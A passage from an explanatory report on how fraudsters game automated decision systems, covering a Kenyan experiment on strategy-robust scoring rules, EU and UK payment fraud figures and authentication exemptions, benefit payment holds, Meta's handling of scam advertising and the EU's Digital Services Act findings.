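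But all 6,000 invented borrowers could take out loans in the same week, before any missed a payment. Fixing the error quickly would then achieve little, because the lender would have no defaults to learn from until the money was gone. If the lender retrained its model during the year, it would also have counted the invented borrowers as examples of good customers.

Lenders' losses to invented borrowers are hard to measure because the defaults look like ordinary bad debt. Any estimate of the total depends on an assumption about how many unpaid loans were made under fake identities.

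### Paying people to game a score in Kenya

Most experiments on gaming decision systems use simulated attackers. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight wanted to see what real people would do when a scoring rule paid them to change their behaviour. With the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, they built an app that recorded how people used their phones, though not the content of their calls or messages. They enrolled 1,557 people, according to their earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

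Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards. The experiment had three stages:

1. In control weeks, people used their phones normally. The researchers compared this with a survey and built rules that predicted characteristics such as income.
2. In later weeks, the app paid people to change one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This measured how hard each behaviour was to change.
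3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it guessed from a person's phone use that they had a high income or some other characteristic. Some people were told only this. Others also saw the formula, and could use sliders to calculate what different behaviour would earn, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) describe in the study's online appendix.

The researchers assumed that small changes are cheap and larger ones increasingly expensive. If a rule pays β cents for each extra action, and making d extra actions costs a person ½ × c × d² cents, the person's net gain is

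β × d − ½ × c × d².

This is largest when d = β / c, so people change a behaviour more when the reward for changing it is large (a high β) or when it is easy to alter (a low c).

The standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The researchers estimated c as 0.480 for calls and 0.035 for texts. By their model, a typical person who knew the rule would make 0.625 / 0.480 = 1.3 more calls and send 0.395 / 0.035 = 11.3 fewer texts. The number of calls would still give some information about income, but differences in texting would mostly be due to people trying to win the reward.

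Some people are better at gaming the system than others. A person at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as a person at the 10th, so the changes added noise that had little to do with income. The researchers could have adjusted for a uniform change, such as everyone sending 11 fewer texts.

Their "strategy-robust" rule uses the weights that should work best after people have responded to them. For income, the researchers cut the deduction for texts from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, which reduces the expected change to about three texts, but left the payment for calls almost as high as before. They also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

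The table gives the root mean squared error, the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, for all the characteristics together.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for gaming, predicted from control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% larger than the secret standard rule's, though that figure is fairly uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1% to 18%. When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

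When nobody had a reason to game it, the robust rule's expected error was only about 2% larger than the standard rule's. A bigger drawback was that measuring how hard it was for people to change each behaviour took weeks of paid experiments. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people to guess. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty, but still improved one of two rules in simulations.

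Lenders more commonly keep the formula secret and retrain the model as behaviour changes. Secrecy worked fairly well in the experiment. People who did not know the formula often guessed wrong, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule penalized. But they had only a week for each challenge and no way to test their guesses, whereas the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months.

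Retraining was less dependable. In simulations, a standard rule did about as well as the robust one after roughly four rounds of retraining, then got worse. The standard rule for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than it would have without retraining. The spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues studied had a similar problem.

The results may not carry over directly to lending. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income and intelligence in this group. The rules had at most three inputs, and the participants were ordinary phone owners who could win about $10. The effort needed to change behaviour would be very different for a professional fraudster with a script that sends texts automatically. Björkegren and colleagues note that decisions could be much worse if a rule's assumptions about how people respond are wrong. To reduce that risk, they used focus groups to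 find the easiest ways to change each behaviour, then taught these to participants before measuring the effort involved.

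## How have payment and benefit systems stood up to fraud?

The pandemic lenders could approve a doubtful loan and leave the loss to the government. When a bank lets a fraudulent payment through, however, the bank or its customer normally bears the loss, so someone close to the decision has a reason to complain. Payment systems have kept fraud to a small and fairly steady share of what they handle, although criminals have changed how they steal.

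### Fraud as a share of payments

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect fraud figures from payment firms across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments from 2022 to 2024. For cards, the rate was 0.026% in the first half of 2022 and between 0.031% and 0.034% in every half-year after that.

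| 2024 | Value of fraud | Share of value | Fraudulent payments | Average fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit transfers | €2.5 billion | 0.001% | 1.17 million | €2,155 |
| Card payments | €1.3 billion | 0.033% | 17.06 million | €76 |
| Direct debits | €112 million | 0.001% | 74,000 | €1,516 |

Total fraud rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, but the overall fraud rate, rounded to 0.002%, can stay the same despite a rise of that size. The rate for transfers, 0.001%, is low partly because their total value includes very large payments between companies. The average transfer was €5,370, more than twice the average fraudulent one. The rate for ordinary customers' transfers is probably above 0.001%, but the combined figures don't show by how much.

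The UK has a longer record for cards. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, puts the ratio of card fraud to spending at 0.084 in 2016 and 0.057 in 2025, apparently in pounds per £100 spent, a fall of about a third. The figures for single years look less reliable. The ratio rose from 0.070 in 2018 to 0.084 in 2019, even though losses fell from their 2018 peak. Both ratios can be right only if card spending fell by more than a fifth in 2019, which is implausible. The long-run fall is easier to believe, because card losses were 4% lower in 2025 than in 2016 even before adjusting for inflation.

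Fraud losses that are a small share of card spending can still be a large share of attempted fraud. In 2025, UK card issuers stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud and lost £595 million, so they missed about 31% by value. In 2016, they missed about 39%. The true shares may be higher, since a thief who fails and tries again could add to the total for prevented fraud each time.

Although the total has stayed steady, how often criminals steal and how much they get from each theft have also changed. UK Finance's figures show this for remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post.

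| Remote purchase fraud in the UK | 2016 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |
| Average loss per case | £300 | £132 |
| Total loss | £432 million | £424 million |

In the earlier formula for losses, the gain per use fell by more than half and the number of uses more than doubled, so total losses hardly changed. UK Finance credits extra identity checks and one-time passcodes with reducing the average loss. Criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing the passcodes, which they use to make purchases or add the stolen card to a digital wallet. Banks refund almost all of these losses, but more than twice as many cards are now affected.

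Cheque fraud in the UK is an example of a sudden attack. Attempted fraud rose from £239 million in 2018 to £604 million in 2019. Banks stopped about 91% of it by value in both years, so their losses rose roughly in proportion, from £20.6 million to £53.6 million. Losses fell to £12.3 million in 2020. It is unclear whether a single flaw caused the surge.

### The EU rule for skipping authentication

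EU law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means customers must prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. The check takes time, and some honest customers give up or make mistakes, so the law lets payment providers skip it for some payments, including those they consider low-risk.

The article that creates this exemption, *Transaction risk analysis*, applies to remote electronic payments. The chapter it belongs to, *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, sets three conditions:

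1. The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment must be at or below a reference rate.
2. The payment must be no larger than the limit that goes with that rate.
3. A risk check carried out in real time must not have found any of a list of warning signs.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017) sets the reference rates.

| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for transfers |
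| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A hypothetical provider that handles €1 billion of remote card payments can skip the check on low-risk payments of up to €250 if its fraud comes to no more than €600,000. To skip it on low-risk payments of up to €500, it must keep fraud below €100,000. The law therefore tolerates some error, but sets a stricter limit for larger payments, where each error costs more.

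The provider loses the exemption for larger payments if its fraud rate rises too far. It is also liable for unauthorized payments that it chose not to authenticate, as the EBA and ECB explain. The pandemic lenders had neither incentive to be careful.

*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines a provider's fraud rate as the value of all fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments, whether or not the customer had to authenticate. Fraudulent payments count even if the provider later recovers the money, which makes the measure stricter. But a low fraud rate among authenticated payments can hide a high rate among those that skipped authentication.

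Suppose the hypothetical provider skips the check on €200 million of its payments and loses 0.2% of that to fraud, or €400,000. It loses 0.02% of the other €800 million, or €160,000. Its overall fraud rate is 0.056%, so it still qualifies for the €250 limit. Yet the rate on the payments that skipped the check is more than three times the reference rate. An attacker who learns which payments the risk check classifies as safe can concentrate on those, and the provider may notice only once customers report the fraud.

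A card payment also involves two providers, the cardholder's bank and the firm that accepts the payment for the shop. The EBA has confirmed that only the provider that wants to use the exemption needs a fraud rate below the reference rate, so the other provider's rate may be much higher.

### Fraud in payments that skip the check

The table compares the reasons for skipping strong authentication on remote card payments in the second half of 2024, based on EBA and ECB figures.

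| Reason for not authenticating | Fraud rate by value |
| --- | --- |
| Provider's analysis rated the payment low-risk | 0.08% |
| Payment was small | 0.11% |
| Shop started the payment under an earlier agreement | 0.12% |
| Payment was one of a regular series | 0.13% |
| Other reasons | 0.16% |

The fraud rate for payments that providers rated low-risk had fallen from 0.11% in late 2022. It was slightly below the 2024 average of 0.091% for all remote card payments, even without the extra check, though a larger difference might be expected if the risk analysis worked well. It was more than twice the 0.033% for all card payments, but that average includes purchases in shops, where fraud is much rarer.

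The worst category was "other reasons", which covers payments that providers reported as falling outside the authentication rules. It made up about a quarter of unauthenticated remote card payments. The EBA and ECB think this share is too high and want to know whether providers are applying the rules correctly. Payments that providers wrongly treat as outside the rules may therefore be a bigger weakness than the low-risk exemption.

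The exemption has performed worse for e-money, a prepaid balance stored electronically. The fraud rate for remote e-money payments rated low-risk was 0.142% in 2024, about eight times the average for all e-money payments.

Comparing payments with and without strong authentication can't show how much fraud the missing checks caused, because providers choose which payments to exempt. Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. Among credit transfers, the authenticated ones had more fraud. The EBA and ECB attribute this to providers authenticating larger and riskier transfers while exempting safer ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts.

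The exemption will probably remain unchanged for several more years. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the Council of the EU adopted its position on a replacement law, the Payment Services Regulation, on 29 October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote and late 2028 or 2029 as the expected start for most of the new provisions.

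The agreed text of the EU's Payment Services Regulation (PSR) keeps strong authentication and explains in more detail when providers can use exemptions, including the one for low-risk payments, according to Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*. The reference fraud rates for that exemption could still change. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, list new technical standards on authentication among the rules due 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

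### Payments that victims make themselves

Strong authentication checks that the person making a payment is the account holder, so it does not help much if a criminal persuades the account holder to pay. UK banks call this authorised push payment fraud, and the EBA and ECB call it manipulation of the payer.

| Fraud losses in the UK | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments the customer did not authorize | £784 million | £703 million | −10% |
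| Payments the customer was tricked into authorizing | £421 million | £576 million | +37% |
| Total | £1,205 million | £1,280 million | +6% |

The same shift occurred in European credit transfers. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Since total transfer fraud rose by 24%, manipulation must have grown from about €1.3 billion to nearly €1.9 billion, while other transfer fraud fell slightly. Commenting on these figures, the EBA (2025) said that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, but that manipulation would require new approaches.

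UK Finance divides these scams into two groups. In the first, the victim means to pay a real person or company, but a criminal diverts the money. Someone buying a house might receive an email that appears to come from their solicitor and gives new account details for the deposit. A bank can often catch this by comparing the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. Such scams made up more than half of losses from authorized fraud in 2020 but just under a quarter in 2025.

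In the second group, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, but that person is a criminal. The victim may be buying a phone that doesn't exist or putting money into a fake investment. Checking the name doesn't help, because it matches. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million, about half of it from investment scams. The average loss was nearly £15,000 per investment scam, compared with £671 per purchase scam.

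Some of these criminals also avoid payments that look unusual. Romance scammers, who pretend to be in a relationship with the victim, received an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, at roughly £640 each. UK Finance explains that investment scams also often begin with small payments, so later, larger ones look less out of place. The criminal benefits from a harmless-looking history, as in synthetic identity fraud, but here the victim's own payments create it.

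The figures are consistent with better authentication having pushed criminals from one kind of fraud to the other, but they can't show whether the same criminals changed methods. Banks record an investment scam when they confirm it, which can be years after the first payment, so part of the rise in 2025 comes from scams that began in earlier years. The UK's refund rules of October 2024 may also have encouraged more victims to come forward. In purchase scams, the share of losses that victims got back rose from 62% in 2024 to 78% in 2025.

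UK Finance argues that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost of fraud, though as a trade body for banks it has an interest in that argument. It reports that 66% of authorized fraud cases start online and 17% by phone or text. But the online cases are mostly small and account for 32% of losses. The origin of another 24% of losses is unknown.

Criminals can also avoid authentication by using cards where the law may not require it. In 2024, the fraud rate on European cards was 17 times the domestic rate when the other payment provider was outside the EEA. These payments accounted for 30% of all card fraud by value.

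### Were any of these failures systemic?

Ordinary card fraud still doesn't meet the earlier definition of a systemic failure, though some of it exploits shared weaknesses. The EBA and ECB suggest that criminals may test large volumes of card numbers where strong authentication isn't required, as in the distributed guessing attack described earlier. But even card fraud from all causes is a very small share of spending.

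Authorized fraud comes closer to systemic failure. Banks share a weakness, which is that an instruction from the real customer usually looks like a good reason to pay. Criminals exploited it in about 248,000 confirmed UK cases in 2025. This may be too broad to count as a single flaw, since a fake investment and a fake solicitor's email work differently and need different remedies. Either way, the third condition isn't met, because banks still make transfers reliably for almost everyone.

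That stability depends partly on who pays for the errors. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the EEA in 2024, or nearly €1.9 billion, compared with 38% of the losses from card fraud. A bank that passes most of its fraud losses on to customers is in little danger of failing because of fraud, even if those customers are badly affected. The low fraud rate therefore shows that the payment system is working, but it is weak evidence of how well the system protects its users.

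The EBA and ECB suspect that a court or bank may treat a payment as authorized just because the customer completed the authentication. If so, authentication protects customers from some fraud but makes it harder for them to get their money back when a fraudster tricks them into completing it.

### Whether the payment can be undone

The speed of a payment affects how much stolen money anyone can recover. Across all types of payment, fraud in the EEA rose 17% in 2024, but the resulting losses rose 23%. The EBA and ECB take this as a sign that providers recovered less of the stolen money than the year before. The comparison is rough, because firms may record a loss in a later period than the fraud that caused it.

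Instant transfers leave very little time to stop a payment. From 2022 to 2024, in the EU countries with full data, the number of instant transfers grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%. The total value of instant transfers grew by 74% and the value of fraudulent ones by 59%. Fraud therefore made up a larger share of transfers but a smaller share of the money, because the average theft fell from about €2,300 to €1,330. UK card fraud has also shifted towards smaller, more frequent thefts.

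Direct debits, by contrast, are easy to undo. Under the main European scheme, a payer can demand a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason. The loss then falls on the business that collected the money or on its bank, so both have a reason to find out what happened. This may help explain why fraud is so low. But providers don't have to investigate whether a refund was due to fraud, so many frauds probably never enter the statistics. Thirteen countries reported no direct debit fraud at all.

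Recorded direct debit fraud rose from €36 million in 2023 to €112 million in 2024, although the number of cases fell by 38%. Germany accounted for €72 million of the 2024 total. A few large frauds can therefore triple losses in a year when the error rate, measured by number of payments, falls.

### Holding a payment before it goes out

A benefit agency can't easily reverse a payment once the recipient has moved the money, but it can wait before paying. Suppose an agency automatically pays claims of $500 if the form is complete and consistent. A group with a list of stolen identities works out what such a form looks like and files 1,000 false claims a day. The agency discovers the scheme after 30 days.

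| Time between approval and payment | Amount claimed | Amount paid | Amount the agency can still cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $15 million | $15 million | $0 |
| 14 days | $15 million | $8 million | $7 million |
| 30 days | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |

The software makes the same 30,000 errors in each row. With a hold, the formula for the loss becomes

loss = rate of reuse × (exposure window − hold) × gain per use,

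as long as the hold is shorter than the exposure window. If it is longer, the agency loses nothing. The amount that criminals claim is therefore a poor measure of the damage, and a very large fraudulent bill may have cost the agency very little.

The calculation assumes that the agency finds the fraud after 30 days whether or not it has paid. That is plausible if it notices a surge of similar claims, or if it writes to each claimant and some of the real people reply that they never applied. It is less plausible if discovery depends on something that happens only after payment, such as a bank reporting suspicious deposits. Holding payments would then also delay discovery and save no money. Invented claimants are harder to catch than stolen identities, because no real person exists to complain.

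A general hold would also delay every honest claimant, including people who need the money for rent. The agency could instead hold only unusual claims, such as those paid into a bank account that has suddenly started receiving many benefits. The group might then spread its claims over more accounts, which would slow it down and cost it money.

The scheme meets the first two conditions because the group used one flaw for 30,000 decisions. Whether it meets the third, and is therefore a systemic failure, depends on the agency's budget and response. A loss of $15 million would hardly affect an agency that pays out $5 billion a year. But if the agency couldn't tell the false claims from the real ones and suspended all payments for several months, honest claimants would not be paid, and the third condition would be met even if the criminals had received nothing.

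## How do scam advertisers and banned content get past moderation at scale?

Many of the scams in which victims authorize the payment themselves begin online, some with an advertisement. The platform earns money by selling the scammer advertising space, while the victim or the victim's bank bears the loss. Similarly, the pandemic lenders collected fees on loans that the government had guaranteed.

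The best-documented case is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November and December 2025, Reuters reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham described a large set of internal Meta documents in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes later republished. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view of how the company deals with fraud.

### From a fraud score to a higher price

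Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. Advertisers who score lower but still look suspicious can keep advertising, but Meta charges them more.

Advertisers buy space on Meta's platforms by auction. In 2024, Meta introduced "penalty bids", which make suspected scammers pay more to win. Suppose a scam takes $30 from victims for every thousand times its ad appears, and the scammer normally pays $10 for those showings. If the penalty raises the price to $15, the scammer still makes a $15 profit and has no reason to stop. A scam that takes only $12 per thousand showings would now lose money. The penalty drives out the least profitable scams first and leaves those that take the most from victims.

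Stone told Reuters that in the months after Meta introduced the penalties, tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The drop in revenue was probably small because Meta sold fewer scam ads but charged more for each.

Meta also blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, according to a 2024 document, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 without being blocked. If each scam ad had a 30% chance of being flagged, a small advertiser could run about 27 ads on average before the eighth flag, and a big spender nearly 1,700 before the 500th. A blocked advertiser could then open a new account with a name, a date of birth and an email address or phone number. Online shops that let customers enter wrong card details a few times have the same problem.

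Some scammers don't need to fool Meta's software, because Meta's rules don't cover what they do. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies, while the rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The rest included ads for fake concert tickets and designer goods at 80% off. A more accurate fraud score would not have stopped these ads unless Meta also changed its rules.

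### What the 95% threshold implies

If Meta's scores are calibrated, then by the rule in the first section, a 95% threshold treats one wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as one missed scammer. Of 100 advertisers who each score 0.90, about 90 are scammers and ten are honest. Banning them all would produce about ten wrongful bans, which count as much as 190 missed scammers. That outweighs the roughly 90 scammers Meta would miss by banning no one, so it leaves all 100 in place.

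That calculation assumes Meta can only ban an advertiser or do nothing. Because it can also charge a penalty, the threshold may imply a lower ratio. Let r be the share of a scammer's harm that the penalty prevents, and k the cost of the penalty to an honest advertiser as a share of the cost of a ban. Banning and charging the penalty are then equally good at a score of 0.95 when

cost of a wrongful ban / cost of a missed scammer = 19 × (1 − r) / (1 − k).

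If the penalty prevents half of the harm and hurts honest advertisers a tenth as much as a ban would, the ratio falls to about 10.6, so Meta would still be treating a wrongful ban as far worse than a missed scammer.

The ratio may make sense for Meta but not for its users. When Meta misses a scammer, it keeps the advertising revenue and bears the victims' losses only indirectly, through fines or lost trust. It is also uncertain whether the scores are calibrated. If 97% of the advertisers who score 0.90 turn out to be scammers, Meta is tolerating more fraud than its threshold suggests.

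New advertisers are especially risky. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. That category is much wider than fraud, and Stone said Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. Even so, the legitimate share is smaller among new advertisers than among loan applications, about 99% of which are legitimate.

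### How many scam ads people see

The documents contain several estimates of the size of the problem, which count different things.

| What Meta estimated | Estimate | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk scam ads | 15 billion showings a day, earning about $7 billion a year | Ads with clear signs of fraud |
| All prohibited ads | 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion | Scams, illegal gambling and other banned products |
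| Unpaid scam attempts | 22 billion a day | Fake dating profiles, fraudulent classified ads and similar posts |

Stone called the 10.1% revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, because the estimate included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give the lower figure. His objection did not address the estimate of 15 billion showings.

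Most people presumably scroll past the ads, so those 15 billion showings produce far fewer victims. But Meta earned only about $1.28 per thousand showings, so a scam can pay for itself even if it fools a tiny share of the people who see it. At that price, a scammer could buy a million showings for $1,280 and recover the money from a single victim.

Meta's personalization can also help scammers find victims. It shows people ads that match their interests, so someone who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more scam ads.

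### Renting a protected account

Meta's business in China is the clearest example of a reusable weakness. The Chinese government bars its citizens from Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which share their accounts with smaller agencies.

Meta gives these accounts a protection it calls "mistake prevention". When the software flags one of their ads, the ad stays up until an employee has reviewed it, which can take days or never happen. This protects honest advertisers from false alarms, but according to one internal document, the delay also gives scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives".

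Suppose an ad appears 100,000 times an hour and takes $30 from victims per thousand showings. If Meta removes it after ten minutes, the scam takes about $500. If the ad stays up for three days awaiting review, it takes $216,000. The software recognizes the ad as suspicious in both cases, so Meta can reduce the loss only by reviewing the ad faster or hiding it during the review, not by improving detection.

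Scammers could buy access to these accounts. One of Meta's official partners advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension" than with other agents. To test how easy it was, Horwitz told three smaller agencies he wanted to run banned cryptocurrency ads. All three agreed, for a sign-up fee of $30 or less and a commission.

Horwitz's ads offered a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta began approving them within 20 minutes, and over a week they reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Dozens of people asked about the investment, and Horwitz told them he was a reporter. Meta's advertising tool also suggested AI-written versions, including one with a question about being tired of living from one pay cheque to the next.

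In the reporter's earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads immediately. But this doesn't prove that the protected accounts kept the later ads running, because the software may never have flagged those ads. His budget of about $300 was also too small to show how often such ads get through.

In May 2025, Meta's staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had run $28 million of prohibited ads in the previous month. Protected accounts made up more than 75% of that spending. Stone said that these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts as a result.

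### How banned Chinese ads fell and came back

Meta's Chinese advertising revenue reached $18.4 billion in 2024. The company calculated that about 19% of it came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a team to deal with the problem, and by the end of the year the share had fallen to 9%.

Meta then asked the team to pause its work. A document attributed the decision to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on verifying new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025, banned ads were back up to about 16% of Chinese revenue.

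Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone also said that Meta's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before users saw them.

The fall to 9% shows that Meta could cut the share of banned ads by about half within months. It does not show how long Meta could have kept the share that low, since the agencies might have found ways around the new checks. But the share rose again after Meta relaxed its enforcement, which could explain the rise even if scammers found no new tricks.

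### Was this an exploited error or a business choice?

Scammers exploited weaknesses in Meta's systems, but the documents show that Meta knew about many of these weaknesses and weighed the cost of fixing them.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. That limit came to about $135 million for the first half of the year and counted revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

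By comparison, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that it thought carried a higher legal risk. The limit was about 4% of that amount, but Meta could remove more than 4% of the ads without exceeding it, because the space from a blocked ad goes to the next bidder. If that bidder pays 90% as much, Meta could block $1.35 billion of scam ads and lose only $135 million. The limit, if it was one, is therefore better evidence of how much revenue Meta was willing to lose than of how many scams it was willing to leave up.

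Meta also planned to cut prohibited ads' share of its revenue from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. These targets suggest that it was willing to give up some of this income, but they also mean that it expected to keep earning billions of dollars a year from prohibited ads.

Checking every advertiser's identity would have been a more thorough remedy. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Staff thought Meta could introduce the checks in any country in under six weeks, but the company chose to do so only where the law required it.

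Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers and threatened to fine it $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified one. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and the company complied. Meta's tests found that compulsory verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. But Meta's software then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, and staff noted that the harm would move there along with the revenue.

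Stone described verification as "not a silver bullet" and said that 70% of Meta's revenue now came from verified advertisers. The 29% reduction partly supports him, since most scam ads remained. Taiwan's government reported much larger falls, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for ads that impersonated someone. These falls can't be attributed to verification alone, because the government had also started scanning ads with its own AI system and collecting reports from the public.

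Lazarus (2025) interviewed Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's advertising integrity work, for *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*. Leathern argued that Meta could measure how often each agency's ads broke the rules and drop the worst agencies. He also thought scams would eventually hurt Meta's business by making people distrust all advertising.

Meta sometimes kept the worst agencies to protect revenue. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese partners that controlled the accounts in the May 2025 sample, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million a month. On this evidence, the gaps began as errors that scammers could exploit, and at least some stayed open because Meta chose not to give up the revenue.

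### The European Commission's findings

EU law limits that choice. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design and use. *Article 35* requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, which may include changes to advertising systems. A platform counts as very large if at least 45 million people in the EU, or 10% of the population, use it each month, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

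These articles don't set a maximum share of scam ads, so a platform can't prove that it has done enough by staying under a limit, and a regulator has to judge whether the platform's measures were reasonable. The EU's payment rules, by contrast, set a precise fraud rate that providers must stay below to skip authentication.

On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the act. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* refers to millions of deceptive ads that had generated billions of showings in the EU. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* summarizes the main findings:

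- Meta listed scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual reports, but the risk stayed largely the same.
- It did not look closely enough at ads that use AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures.
- It did not introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in large volumes, often automatically.
- It did not give users adequate tools for reporting the ads.

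A senior EU official called Meta's existing measures "easily circumventable", according to the Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*. The European Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and let users report large numbers of suspected scams. It also wants Meta to share early warnings with trusted organizations such as banks, as Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports.

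Stone rejected the findings outright and stressed that they were preliminary. He said Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before any user reported them. The company also said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

Meta removes scam ads on a large scale, but the removal figures don't measure how many it misses. The 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it would be the same if another 159 million scam ads had stayed up. An ad that nobody reported may still have reached thousands of people before Meta found it. The 159 million can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, because the first figure counts ads and the second counts the times ads are shown.

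A better sign of progress is Stone's earlier claim that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The drop could mean that people were seeing fewer scams, or that some had stopped reporting them because it had no effect. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports of fraudulent messages a week, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. When a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter, she and her friends reported it repeatedly. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports, but the account was still up about a month later. At least five people she knew had lost money by the time Meta took it down.

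The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* reports that Meta agreed in November 2026 to let EU users reach its tools for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. It has four months to make the change. Users may then file more reports even if the number of scams doesn't rise.

Consumer groups think other platforms have the same problem. *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, by BEUC, the umbrella organization for European consumer groups, calls for similar investigations of TikTok and Google. But an internal Meta review from April 2025, based on forums where fraudsters discuss their trade, concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

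If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue was above $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be more than $12 billion. In the documents Reuters saw, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, much less than it earned from scam ads. The maximum fine would change that comparison, but the actual fine could be far smaller. According to Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*, Poland has asked the Commission to fine Meta €250 million. That is about 0.14% of Meta's annual revenue.

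### Altered copies of a banned video

Content that everyone agrees should come down can also get past moderation. In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. Other people then uploaded copies of the video. Platforms automatically blocked many copies but missed others that people had altered.

Platforms look for copies by computing a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from each video. The simplest kind changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. A perceptual fingerprint changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. The platform treats two videos as the same if their perceptual fingerprints differ by no more than a set amount, which works like the threshold in a lending system.

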